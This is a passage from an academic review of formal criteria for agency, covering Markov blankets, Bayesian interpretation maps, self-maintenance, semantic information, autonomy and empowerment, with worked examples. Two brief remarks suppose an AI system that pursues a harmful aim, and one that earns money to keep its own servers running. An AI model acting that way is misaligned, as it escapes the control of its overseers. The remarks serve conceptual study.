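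Michael Kirchhoff and co-authors try to restore the distinction by separating "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulum clocks that synchronize through a shared beam perform only the mere kind. The adaptive kind requires a model of the future consequences of the system's own actions. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but the model requirement then determines which systems count as agents, and the Markov blanket only marks the system's boundary. Anyone applying the criterion must also show that the system has such a model and that the model is not just an observer's description of the system.

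Much of the applied work doesn't depend on the claim that agents that minimize free energy emerge wherever there is a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that researchers don't rely on this claim when they assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy and then model its behaviour.

### How few systems meet the conditions

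The opposite complaint is that the mathematics holds for too few systems. One reason is that a system that runs continuously can have the right pattern of causes without having a blanket. Suppose a heater warms both a room and the circuit board of its own controller. The heater is an active state, the room is external and the board is internal, so the causes run in the directions Friston requires. But the room and the board both warm slowly. If the heater is on and the board is hot, the heater has probably been on for some time, so the room is probably warm. The board's temperature therefore gives information about the room's, even to someone who already knows the heater's present state.

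A linear version puts a number on this. Let h be the heater's output, r the room's temperature and c the board's, all measured from their averages:

dh/dt = −h + noise, dr/dt = −r + h + noise, dc/dt = −c + h + noise,

with independent noise of equal strength in each. In the long run, the correlation between r and c is 0.33. Among moments with the same h it is still 0.2, and a blanket would require it to be 0.

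Friston's original paper defined a Markov blanket by which variables directly influence which, and later papers defined it by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. Friston's argument requires a blanket that satisfies both.

The argument also requires that the circulating part of the motion not cross between the inside, the blanket and the outside. Biehl and colleagues show that this requirement, combined with the permitted arrows, leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. Sensory states then no longer directly affect internal states, and active states no longer directly affect external ones, so it is doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

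Friston's original paper includes a lemma that rewrites the motion of any such system as a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample to the lemma as stated. They also find a gap in the next step, which is meant to show that the guess q equals the correct probabilities. The step relies on the distance between the two staying the same under small changes in the internal and active states, but a constant distance can still be large. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these problems can be fixed.

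Aguilera and colleagues examine how often the conditions hold in the simplest relevant case, linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly. They find approximate blankets, but exact ones only for special combinations of influences, and the departures from an exact blanket generally grow as the influences get stronger. The inside, the blanket and the outside must also influence one another symmetrically to keep the circulating motion from crossing the boundary. Living things generally interact with their surroundings asymmetrically, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest that they need to do so to stay different from their environment and to regulate the exchange of matter and energy with it.

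Even where these conditions hold, the argument relies on treating the average rate of change as if it were the rate of change of the average. Suppose an external variable y and a blanket variable b each decay towards zero under equal noise, and each pulls on the other with strength 0.5:

dy/dt = −y + 0.5b + noise, db/dt = −b + 0.5y + noise.

The most likely value of y is then 0.5b. If b falls from 2 to 1, the most likely y falls from 1 to 0.5. But the average rate of change of y for a given b is −0.5b + 0.5b, which is always zero. Someone who used this average to predict the most likely y would wrongly conclude that it never changes. For weakly coupled linear systems, Aguilera and colleagues find that the two rates agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its environment without affecting it, in which case it cannot act and hardly counts as an agent.

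Some proponents now claim only that systems appear to perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues respond with an analogy to animals, which may maximize their fitness on average across a population, though that average is a poor guide to what one animal will do, since this depends on its own history. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel reply directly in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), where they discuss the ambiguity between the two rates and argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy. Their reply may make a version of the mathematics defensible, but a statement about averages is still weak evidence about what a particular system is doing.

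The results of Aguilera and colleagues are also limited, because they expect nonlinear systems to do worse but don't prove it. A combination of influences rare among all possible ones could still be common among organisms if natural selection favoured it. Their case is strongest where it depends on symmetry, since a system that takes in food and expels waste can hardly interact symmetrically with its surroundings.

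A criterion can be both too wide and too rarely satisfied if the wrong systems satisfy it. One such system is a row of four beads in a warm liquid, with springs between neighbours and a loose tether on each bead. Each spring pulls equally hard on both its ends, so the influences are symmetric and no motion circulates. The two middle beads form an exact blanket between the outer two. A living cell, with its one-way flows of energy and matter, probably has only an approximate blanket. A defender of the criterion who wants to include the cell has to accept approximate blankets and say how good the approximation must be, and still needs another requirement to exclude the beads.

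### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, leave the real environment out altogether. They start with a machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An observer who wants to attribute beliefs to the machine supplies three things:

- a set of hidden states for the beliefs to be about
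- a model of how the hidden states change and produce the machine's inputs
- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states.

The internal states count as beliefs only if they change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever the machine can go from state m to state m′ on receiving input s, every hidden state h must satisfy

ψ(h given m′) × P(s given m) = P(h, s given m).

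The right-hand side is the probability, according to the model and the belief ψ(m), that the next input is s and the next hidden state is h. Summing it over all h gives P(s given m). Dividing both sides by P(s given m) shows that the new belief must be the old one updated on s.

One of their examples is a machine that receives a stream of pluses and minuses and stores only the number of pluses minus the number of minuses, k. An observer can interpret it as trying to work out which of two coins produces the stream, one that gives a plus 75 per cent of the time or one that gives a plus 25 per cent of the time. The map assigns the first coin a probability of 3^k / (1 + 3^k), which is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2. Suppose the machine is at k = 1 and receives a plus. Bayes' rule gives

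(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9,

which is what the map assigns to k = 2. After a minus, the rule gives 0.5, which matches k = 0.

Under this map, a very similar counter with limited memory does not meet the condition for being a Bayesian reasoner. If the counter could go no higher than 3, another plus at k = 3 would leave its state, and therefore its belief, at 0.964, whereas Bayes' rule requires 0.988.

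The condition does not require the beliefs to be true. If the stream alternates between plus and minus, the counter at k = 0 moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.75. Its beliefs never reflect the pattern, but its updates are consistent. The free energy principle, in its current formulations, derives the model from the steady pattern of the real system and environment. Virgo and colleagues see separating the model from the real system and environment as an advantage, partly because they no longer have to assume a steady pattern. The separation also allows for creatures whose beliefs are sometimes wrong.

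The same machine can have several consistent interpretations. A machine that counts pluses and minuses separately can be interpreted as estimating the bias of a single coin, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After two pluses, this interpretation gives the next plus a probability of 0.75. An observer could equally use the difference between the counts to interpret the machine as choosing between the same two coins as before, which gives the next plus a probability of 0.70. The machine's dynamics do not favour either interpretation.

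An observer can also make a lot of erratic behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule by attributing complete certainty to a system. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states: unsure, sure of the first hypothesis and sure of the second. Its first input makes it sure of one hypothesis. If a later input contradicts that hypothesis, the machine's belief gave that input zero probability, so Bayes' rule does not specify an update and the machine can go to any state.

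### Adding goals to beliefs

A reasoner that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo add actions and goals by interpreting the machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and each action earns a reward that depends on that state. Besides updating its beliefs correctly, the machine must choose the best action for its current belief:

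output(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where π* is the optimal policy for the decision problem. The machine never observes the reward, which exists only in the interpretation. One of their examples has a number between 0 and 1 as its internal state, which represents the probability that the first of two hidden states is the true one. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, which is the known optimal policy for a standard problem.

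The perfect thermostat qualifies as an agent under this definition. Suppose its internal state is its latest temperature reading and, in the observer's model, each morning is equally likely to be cold or warm and the reading is always correct. The internal state then represents certainty about the temperature, and heating only when it is cold is optimal for comfort. The jammed thermostat also qualifies, with the goal of keeping the heater on.

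The sticky thermostat does not qualify when described as a machine with two states, "on" and "off". After either reading, it can end up in either state. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every state of a finite machine can follow every other on every input, all the states must represent the same belief. The sticky thermostat therefore has one belief but two outputs, and an optimal policy assigns only one output to each belief. It would still fail if the relay stuck only once in a billion mornings, even though its MEG score for comfort would be almost perfect.

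This is a serious drawback for a test of physical systems, because few are entirely free of noise. It resembles the complaint that exact Markov blankets are rare. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition covers exact Bayesian updating but not approximate inference. Virgo and colleagues expect that someone could write similar conditions for approximate inference. Such conditions would admit the sticky thermostat, but they would need a tolerance, and a loose tolerance would admit many other systems too.

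### The doubt that agents can be told apart at all

McGregor and colleagues attribute goals and beliefs to a system from its behaviour alone, ignoring its internal states, and don't claim that the system really has them. In their framework, a goal is an event that counts as success, and the system behaves as if it wanted to maximize the probability of succeeding at least once.

This small change affects how the attributed beliefs must develop. Suppose a stranded sailor wants at least one ship to see her signal. With probability 0.9, a ship to the north has already seen her first flare. Otherwise, the only ship is to the south. She cannot tell which, and any further flare will be visible in only one direction. She should fire the next one to the south, even though the ship is probably to the north, because if it is there, it has already seen her signal.

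An observer who assumed she was still trying for her first success would conclude that she believed the ship was to the south. McGregor and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way can always follow Bayes' rule if they are also updated on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. The observer can also redefine the goal so that only the first success counts, in which case ordinary updating is enough. Neither guarantee extends to every system with limited memory. A driver who cannot remember which junctions he has passed may do best by choosing at random, and his behaviour need not fit beliefs updated in either way.

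*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) doubts that anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether a behaviour is optimal for some task. This goes further than the authors' theorem that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal. The paper notes that methods that try to draw the distinction this way assume that well-defined classes of agents and non-agents already exist.

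More observation cannot remove this doubt, because the theorem already assumes knowledge of the full policy. But the theorem lets the observer choose any goal and any environment, while the tests of MacDermott and colleagues and of Orseau and colleagues restrict that choice. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on a system's memory or computing power will explain why some attributions are more useful than others.

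Looking inside the system narrows the choice, since an interpretation map has to fit every internal transition as well as the outputs, but the counting machine still has two interpretations. Virgo and colleagues mention that the machine's history might decide between them, because a designer may have intended one interpretation or evolution may have selected for it. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of evidence when they consider the process that created a system, whereas Biehl and Virgo's definition depends only on the finished machine.

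## Self-maintenance as the mark of an agent

A living thing has at least one goal that no observer has to choose for it, because it must keep doing things to stay alive. Some researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology therefore treat self-maintenance as the mark of an agent. The free energy principle also starts from persistence, but it covers stones, which persist without doing anything. By contrast, *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to work to keep itself in existence.

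The idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the parts that keep the network going, including a boundary around it. A cell's reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. Enactivism, the school of thought that grew out of this work, traces agency and mind to this kind of organisation.

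### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

The condition of individuality requires a system to separate itself from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer had to draw every agent's boundary, someone else would have to draw the observer's, and so on without end. They look instead for a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but is not part of it, because the sun does not depend on the plant. A gas in a container fails the condition because only the container holds it together. The gas also fails the other two conditions. No system could fail individuality alone, because actions and norms must belong to an individual.

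The condition of interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets its needs, but it fails this condition because the mother does the warming. It is hard to say what makes something a source. Supplying the energy cannot be necessary, because a gliding bird uses energy from the wind. Statistical influence is also an unreliable guide, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way.

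Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation. A system and its environment affect each other all the time, but an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which they do so:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S).

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern their interaction. The system changes one of these conditions, p, during a limited period T. For instance, the diver's muscles replace standing on rock with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable, so the asymmetry may depend on how someone writes the equations.

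The condition of normativity requires the system to regulate the interaction by a standard that comes from its own organisation. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but doesn't regulate it by any such standard. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that a bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, whereas it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

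A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts, it drives its own movement, and moving towards food helps it survive.

According to Ohmura and colleagues, Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that this definition is hard to put into mathematics. Barandiaran and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that, ideally, one could apply a definition almost automatically to a model with unlabeled variables and find the agent, its boundary and its norms. Their own definition still needs someone to interpret the model.

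### Where a norm could come from in a simulation

Viability is the part of the definition that researchers have formalised most fully. It is the range of conditions within which a system continues to exist as the system it is. The simplest approach is to set the limits by hand, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. But such a limit is the modeller's norm, whereas the theory requires one that follows from how the system works.

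A toy protocell, a very simple precursor of a living cell, can have such a limit. Let x be the amount of a catalyst that helps to make more of itself from food, and let f be the food supply:

dx/dt = f × x² / (1 + x²) − x.

The first term is production and the second is decay. When f = 2.5, the two balance at x = 0.5 and at x = 2. A cell that starts with x above 0.5 settles at 2, and one that starts below 0.5 decays to 0. The threshold of 0.5 comes from the balance between the two terms rather than from a parameter set to that value. If f stays below 2, decay exceeds production at every positive x, and every cell eventually dies.

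Barandiaran and Egbert studied a more detailed model that couples a minimal metabolism to a mechanism for climbing gradients. They distinguish a viable region from a precarious one, where the system is still alive but will die unless its surroundings change. The toy cell is in the precarious region at x = 0.4 and f = 2.5. It can recover only if f rises above x + 1/x = 2.9, and this required change gives the norm a direction. In separate work, Barandiaran uses such directions to classify failures. Swimming towards food too slowly is subfunctional, swimming away from it is malfunctional, and not swimming at all is nonfunctional.

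### A glider's limits

The equation for the protocell assumes that there is a cell for x to describe, whereas in the Game of Life, individuals can form out of simpler parts and dissolve back into them. The game is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that rebuilds itself one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Randall Beer began to analyse gliders as autopoietic systems in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

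Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, show how a glider's organisation determines what it can survive:

1. Treat each use of the game's rules on a three-by-three patch as a process that turns the central cell on, turns it off or leaves it alone.
2. Link each process to the processes that its result helps to trigger. For a glider in any surroundings it can survive, this gives 352 processes and 5,912 links. The network feeds back into itself, apart from 32 processes that only produce waste the glider leaves behind.
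3. Work out from the links how the processes fit together in space, and which changes in its surroundings the glider can survive.
4. Sort every possible combination of a glider and its surroundings by whether the glider will still exist at the next step.

The surroundings have to include two layers of cells, because the outer layer affects the squares the glider is about to move into. About 1.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations contain a glider that will survive the next step, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ contain one that will not, so the glider survives in only about one combination in 786. But this count treats all surroundings as equally likely, and a glider on an otherwise empty grid would go on forever.

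Even here, the observer must choose what counts as death. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the organisation, but note that the line between survival and death would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as a survivor. They also don't yet know how to extend the method to continuous systems, which they would probably need to do to apply it to a real cell.

The glider cannot sense the outer layer of cells that helps determine whether it is about to die. A system can avoid death without such sensing, as a bacterium can stay alive by following sugar without sensing how close it is to starving. But nothing in the analysis shows that the glider changes its behaviour to survive. Beer and colleagues present it as an emergent individual, and it would need to meet the other two conditions to be an agent.

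### Scrambling what a system knows

Many systems keep themselves going, but fewer need information about their surroundings to do it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to maintain its own existence. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large measure of such information. Their calculation has five steps:

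1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time τ and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Let both run, and calculate the system's viability V at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's states, because living things occupy very few of the states open to them. By one estimate, the atoms of a bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as those that make a living one.
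3. Start again with the system's states paired at random with the environment's states. Mathematically, this replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x) × p(y).
4. Subtract the scrambled viability from the actual one. The difference is the viability value of the information.
5. Scramble only part of the information by treating some states of the environment as the same. Find the version that leaves V unchanged while preserving the least mutual information. What remains is the amount of semantic information.

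The value in step 4 is the viability a system loses by a fixed time, so it does not give the time of death.

In one of their models, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five squares and knows which square contains food. The food is equally likely to be in any square, so this knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent walks towards the food and eats it when it gets within one square. If it hasn't eaten within five steps, it dies, which adds 100 bits of entropy.

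Scrambling leaves the agent with a random belief about where the food is. The agent can reach food in any of the three middle squares whatever it believes. But the food is at either end with probability 2/5, and then three of the five possible beliefs keep the agent too far away. The probability of death is therefore about 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24, and the lost viability is roughly 0.24 × 100 = 24 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's full calculation gives 22.1 bits.

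The agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in one of the three middle squares, or at the right end. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The amount of semantic information is the entropy of this distribution, 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also model an agent that walks away from where it believes the food is. Its knowledge has a value of −13.7 bits, because it would do better with random beliefs. But it still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, since that amount doesn't depend on whether the information helps or harms the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure is best for identifying agents. The value seems better for finding systems that maintain themselves, because an agent that starves itself would score as highly on the amount as one that feeds itself.

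A bacterium takes measurements as it swims, so the information it starts with matters less than the information it picks up on the way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore offer a second version of their measure that scrambles the flow of information from the environment at every step.

### Flames, hurricanes and chess programs

A candle flame vaporises wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat that vaporises more. Each process would stop without the other, so the flame arguably counts as an individual. But it doesn't change how it gets wax when the supply runs low, so it seems to fail the requirement to regulate its interaction with the environment. A hurricane similarly sustains itself with heat from the sea but doesn't steer towards warmer water.

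Kolchinsky and Wolpert reach the same conclusion about hurricanes by a different argument. If a hurricane were moved to another region of warm ocean under a cool atmosphere, it would be about as likely to exist an hour later as if it had not been moved. Its information about its surroundings therefore has little value for it, as is true of a rock over a year. Such information is more valuable to birds that have hidden food, because if they were moved to random forests, they could not find their stores and more of them would die.

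This verdict depends on the starting distribution. Suppose half the candles in a set are tall and alight, and the other half have burnt down and gone out. Whether a candle is alight then carries 1 bit of information about whether it has wax. Scrambling puts half the flames on empty stubs, where they go out, and leaves half the wax under unlit wicks. A minute later, a quarter of the candles are alight, compared with half if nobody had scrambled them. If viability is the probability of being alight, a kind of definition that Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow, the flame has 1 bit of semantic information, even though the flame never used that information.

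Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that users could make the choice of starting distribution less subjective by picking the one that maximises the value of the information. This makes the problem with the candles worse. If a share a of the candles are lit and have wax, and the rest are unlit and have none, the value is a − a², which is largest at a = ½. The recommended distribution therefore makes the flame look like an agent. Starting only with lit candles would fix the problem, because being lit would then carry no information about the wax.

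A chess program fails for the opposite reason, since it uses information well but not to maintain itself. If someone fed it the wrong board positions, it would play badly, but its computer would run for just as long. If a company deleted every program that lost, information about the board would help the program survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure therefore doesn't exclude artefacts as such, and they intend it to apply to any physical system.

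### Whether artefacts have norms of their own

Barandiaran and colleagues would probably still exclude the chess program. They write that a system should not count as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function it optimises. Checkmate counts as success because people decided so, and losing makes no difference to the program's organisation. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people give an artefact its identity, while an organism has its own.

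The obvious objection to this criterion is that it excludes very capable systems by definition. A coding assistant fails it because its aims came from training and its own existence is not at stake, but failing the criterion does not make the assistant any safer if it pursues a harmful aim. The criterion also admits very simple living things such as bacteria. The test of Orseau and colleagues might well classify a bacterium as a device, because "turn less often while the sugar is increasing" is such a short rule. Someone using the self-maintenance criterion to look for dangerous optimisers would therefore miss the coding assistant and flag the bacterium.

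The objection is partly too strong, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that self-sustaining patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices could also supply norms. They don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) extends the account from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. An AI system that earned money to pay for its own servers and repaired them when they failed would come closer to meeting the conditions than a more capable system that did neither.

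Allowing habits to supply norms also helps enactivists account for people who act against their own survival. A hunger striker is clearly an agent, and the norm could come from a commitment that the person sustains by acting on it. Mojica, in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, argues that the standard for judging an interaction may come from a self-maintaining system other than the agent, which could cover an employee who follows a company's rules. But the more sources of norms enactivists accept, the harder it becomes to exclude artefacts. They could reply that a habit fades without exercise, whereas a trained network's weights persist when nobody runs it. This difference is real, but it concerns how the goal persists and has little to do with how competently the system pursues it.

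Ohmura and colleagues separate the question of whether a system starts its own actions from the question of whether it made its own boundary, which the enactivist definition joins together. They argue that a system can start its own actions if the cause arises inside it, which requires the system to have a boundary but not to have made it. On that view, a robot in a casing that someone else built could still be the source of its actions.

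### Agency without self-maintenance

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti seek a definition that assumes less than that of Barandiaran and colleagues, which they argue is neither minimal nor fully naturalised because it relies on ideas such as action and norms. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They place this definition between Carlo Rovelli's account, which they interpret as counting every interacting system as an agent, and Giulio Tononi's, which they interpret as requiring some degree of consciousness.

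At its simplest, modelling here only requires a system to sort what it receives from the environment into categories. More complex agents have feedback among their models, and the most complex also use stored patterns or imagine future situations. The chess program qualifies easily because it represents the board and chooses its next move accordingly. Its survival doesn't matter under this criterion.

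Barzegar and colleagues say that four electrons might also count as an agent if they form a structure that can model their surroundings. An atom could count as an agent when described as a collection of particles but not when described as a single thing, because something without parts has no structure to organise information with. Barzegar and colleagues accept that agency depends on the description in this way. They say that which systems meet their definition is an empirical question, but an experimenter would need to know what distinguishes four electrons that categorise their surroundings from four that merely respond to them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can answer the corresponding question about their own agent by scrambling its information and checking whether it starves.

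## Information measures: autonomy, individuality and empowerment

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much a system's information contributes to its survival. Other information-theoretic measures leave out survival and quantify how far a system determines its own next state, how much information it carries from its past into its future, or how much its actions can change what it later senses. These measures are easy to apply because none requires a goal or a utility function, but they can give high scores to systems that are merely regular or powerful.

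### Autonomy and closure

Nils Bertschinger and co-authors proposed a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). Let S be the present state of a system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. In its simplest form, the measure is

A = I(S′; S given E),

which is the information that S provides about S′ to someone who already knows E. The full version uses the environment's history instead of its present state. Either way, the system gets no credit for regularities that come from outside.

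According to *Autonomy*, this works well if the system cannot influence its environment. But suppose a lamp runs on a timer and is the only light in a room. The room's brightness then reveals whether the lamp is on, so the lamp's own state adds nothing and A is zero, even though the lamp controls everything. For a system with full control of its environment, Bertschinger and co-authors leave the environment out and use

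A* = I(S′; S).

A related idea is informational closure. A system is closed if the environment provides no information about its next state beyond what its present state already provides. A clock in a sealed box is closed in a trivial way, because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) also requires the system to carry information about its environment:

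NTIC = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E given S).

This always equals A* − A. The table gives the values in bits for four lamps, each of which is on half the time.

| Lamp | A | A* | I(S′; E given S) | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timer flips it at every step, while its surroundings vary at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone tosses a coin at every step and sets it to match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is on every night and off every day | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
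| Someone tosses a coin at every step and flips it on heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first lamp is a clock, so its present state perfectly predicts its future and it gets the highest possible score for autonomy, even though it has no goals. Bertschinger (2009), in the short research report *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and a system can have memory without using it for anything. Suppose a coin lies on each of many tables, and half the coins are heads up. Each coin's present state provides 1 bit about its next state, so the coins score as high as the clock. But a single coin watched over time never changes, so there is no uncertainty for its state to reduce and it scores zero. The score therefore depends on whether the probabilities come from one system's record or from a collection of systems. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026)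 develops a related notion that avoids such collections by using algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

The record of the third lamp does not show why it is on at night. It might have a timer that flips it every half-day, or a slow light sensor that switches it on after a light half-day and off after a dark one. Both lamps would produce the same record and the same four numbers. Bertschinger and co-authors therefore define a causal version of autonomy for cases where the structure of the interaction is known. If someone sets the lamp and the daylight independently at random, the timer lamp's state still provides 1 bit about its next state, while the sensor lamp's provides none. This doesn't settle the case of the fourth lamp, whose next state depends on a combination of its present state and the coin. According to *Autonomy*, control in such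 cases cannot be attributed to either side alone.

The researchers who introduced non-trivial closure suggested that it might capture an abstract notion of modelling that doesn't depend on finding explicit representations inside the system. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) examines this idea using a Bayesian learner, which clearly models its environment.

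A difficulty with NTIC is that it scores a system with a fixed routine in predictable surroundings higher than one that has learned about unpredictable surroundings. An example of such a learner is the machine that counts pluses minus minuses to tell a 75 per cent coin from a 25 per cent coin. Its environment here consists of the coin and the flip it is about to read. After many flips, the count almost certainly identifies the coin, so I(S′; E) approaches 1 bit. But each flip still brings 0.81 bits that the machine could not have predicted, so its NTIC levels off at 0.19 bits. The street lamp with a timer scores 1 bit.

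### Organisms, colonies and driven systems

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They use three of the same quantities under new names:

- organismal individuality is A*, or I(S′; S)
- colonial individuality is A, or I(S′; S given E)
- environmental determination is I(S′; E given S).

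To justify the names, Krakauer and colleagues divide the information about a system's next state into four parts. Some is unique to the system, some is unique to the environment, some is available from either, and some is available only from the two together. Organismal individuality is the sum of the system's unique part and the part available from either. A well-adapted organism scores highly because it carries much information about its surroundings. Colonial individuality is the sum of the system's unique part and the part that requires both. Krakauer and colleagues intend it for microbes, which carry little information about their surroundings and regulate themselves by continually interacting with them. Environmental determination identifies structures such as vortices, which a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

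The lamp that someone flips when a coin lands heads therefore has the highest possible colonial individuality, which suggests that the names imply more than the formulas measure. The names have also changed. In the 2014 preprint of the same work, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues expected organisms to score highly on A and colonies on A* − A. By 2020, they were using A as the measure for colonies and A* for organisms, though the formulas were the same.

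Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the measures with two units, a system s and an environment e, that each take the value +1 or −1. Leaving out a constant bias, the system's next value is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−2(αs + βe + γse)]).

Here α is the influence of the system's own state, β is the influence of the environment and γ is the influence of the two in combination. When γ is large, organismal individuality persists only if α is large too, and colonial individuality is clearest when α and β are small.

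The case where β is large and the other two are zero is more troubling. The system then simply copies its environment. If the environment is random, environmental determination is 1 bit and organismal individuality is zero, as one would hope. But Krakauer and colleagues also try an environment with memory, which keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.98, and organismal individuality is then 0.87 bits. They interpret this as the system internalising the flow of information from outside. A weathervane in a steady wind fits the same description, although it keeps pointing the same way only because the wind does not change.

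*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to groups of species in a model ecosystem, with the remaining species as each group's environment. The approach doesn't need a membrane or any other physical boundary, and it can find individuals within individuals. Baltieri counts this among its strengths but objects that the approach leaves out action. The formulas also don't determine where an individual ends, because adding variables to the system never lowers organismal or colonial individuality.

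### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that puts action at the centre. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its own later inputs:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; X),

where A is the action, X is the later input and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. In information theory, this maximum is called the capacity of the channel from A to X.

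Suppose a robot can set a switch to "left" or "right", and the signal it later receives matches its choice 90 per cent of the time. If it chooses each setting half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the signal. Knowing the choice reduces this to 0.47 bits, which is due to noise, so the action carries 0.53 bits of information about the signal. If the robot chose "left" 90 per cent of the time, the signal would be easier to predict without knowing the choice, and the action would carry only 0.21 bits. An even split gives the most information, so the robot's empowerment is 0.53 bits.

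The action can also be a sequence of moves. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains that, in a world without chance, a system that maximises its empowerment goes to the state from which it can reach the most other states. On a grid where a system can move up, down, left or right, two moves from an open square can end in any of nine squares, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If bumping into a wall leaves the system where it is, two moves from a corner can end in six squares, or 2.58 bits, so a system that maximises its empowerment would leave the corner.

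In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the measure by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They suggest that having options is a good stand-in for being prepared, which is a good stand-in for the prospects of surviving and reproducing. They discuss a hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, but don't regard the evidence so far as conclusive.

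Empowerment is flawed as a measure of agency because it ignores how a system chooses its actions. A crane operator and a random number generator wired to the same controls and sensors have the same empowerment, because the maximum depends on what the controls can do. The random number generator would have a MEG of zero for every goal. Salge and colleagues state that empowerment measures a system's potential to change the future, whether or not the system uses it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about people, noting that it uses the best way of choosing actions only to score a person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. Treating empowerment as agency therefore confuses agency with power. It can also miss agency, since a chess player with one legal move has no empowerment over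 that move, however well she has played.

The user also has to say which variables are actions and which are inputs. If someone treated a falling leaf's tilt as its action and its later position as its input, the leaf would have some empowerment too.

Empowerment is more useful as a candidate goal. A researcher could use the empowerment of each state as the utility function in MacDermott and colleagues' test, and check how well that function predicts a system's behaviour. A high score would then reflect how the system behaves, and the researcher would not have to guess its specific goal.

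### Different networks behind the same behaviour

Systems with the same inputs and outputs can also work differently inside. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on simulated animals. Each had a small network of sensors, hidden units and motors that had evolved to navigate a simple space, and some versions of the task required memory. Separate runs of evolution produced successful networks with different wiring. In some, signals passed only from sensors towards motors, while others had loops.

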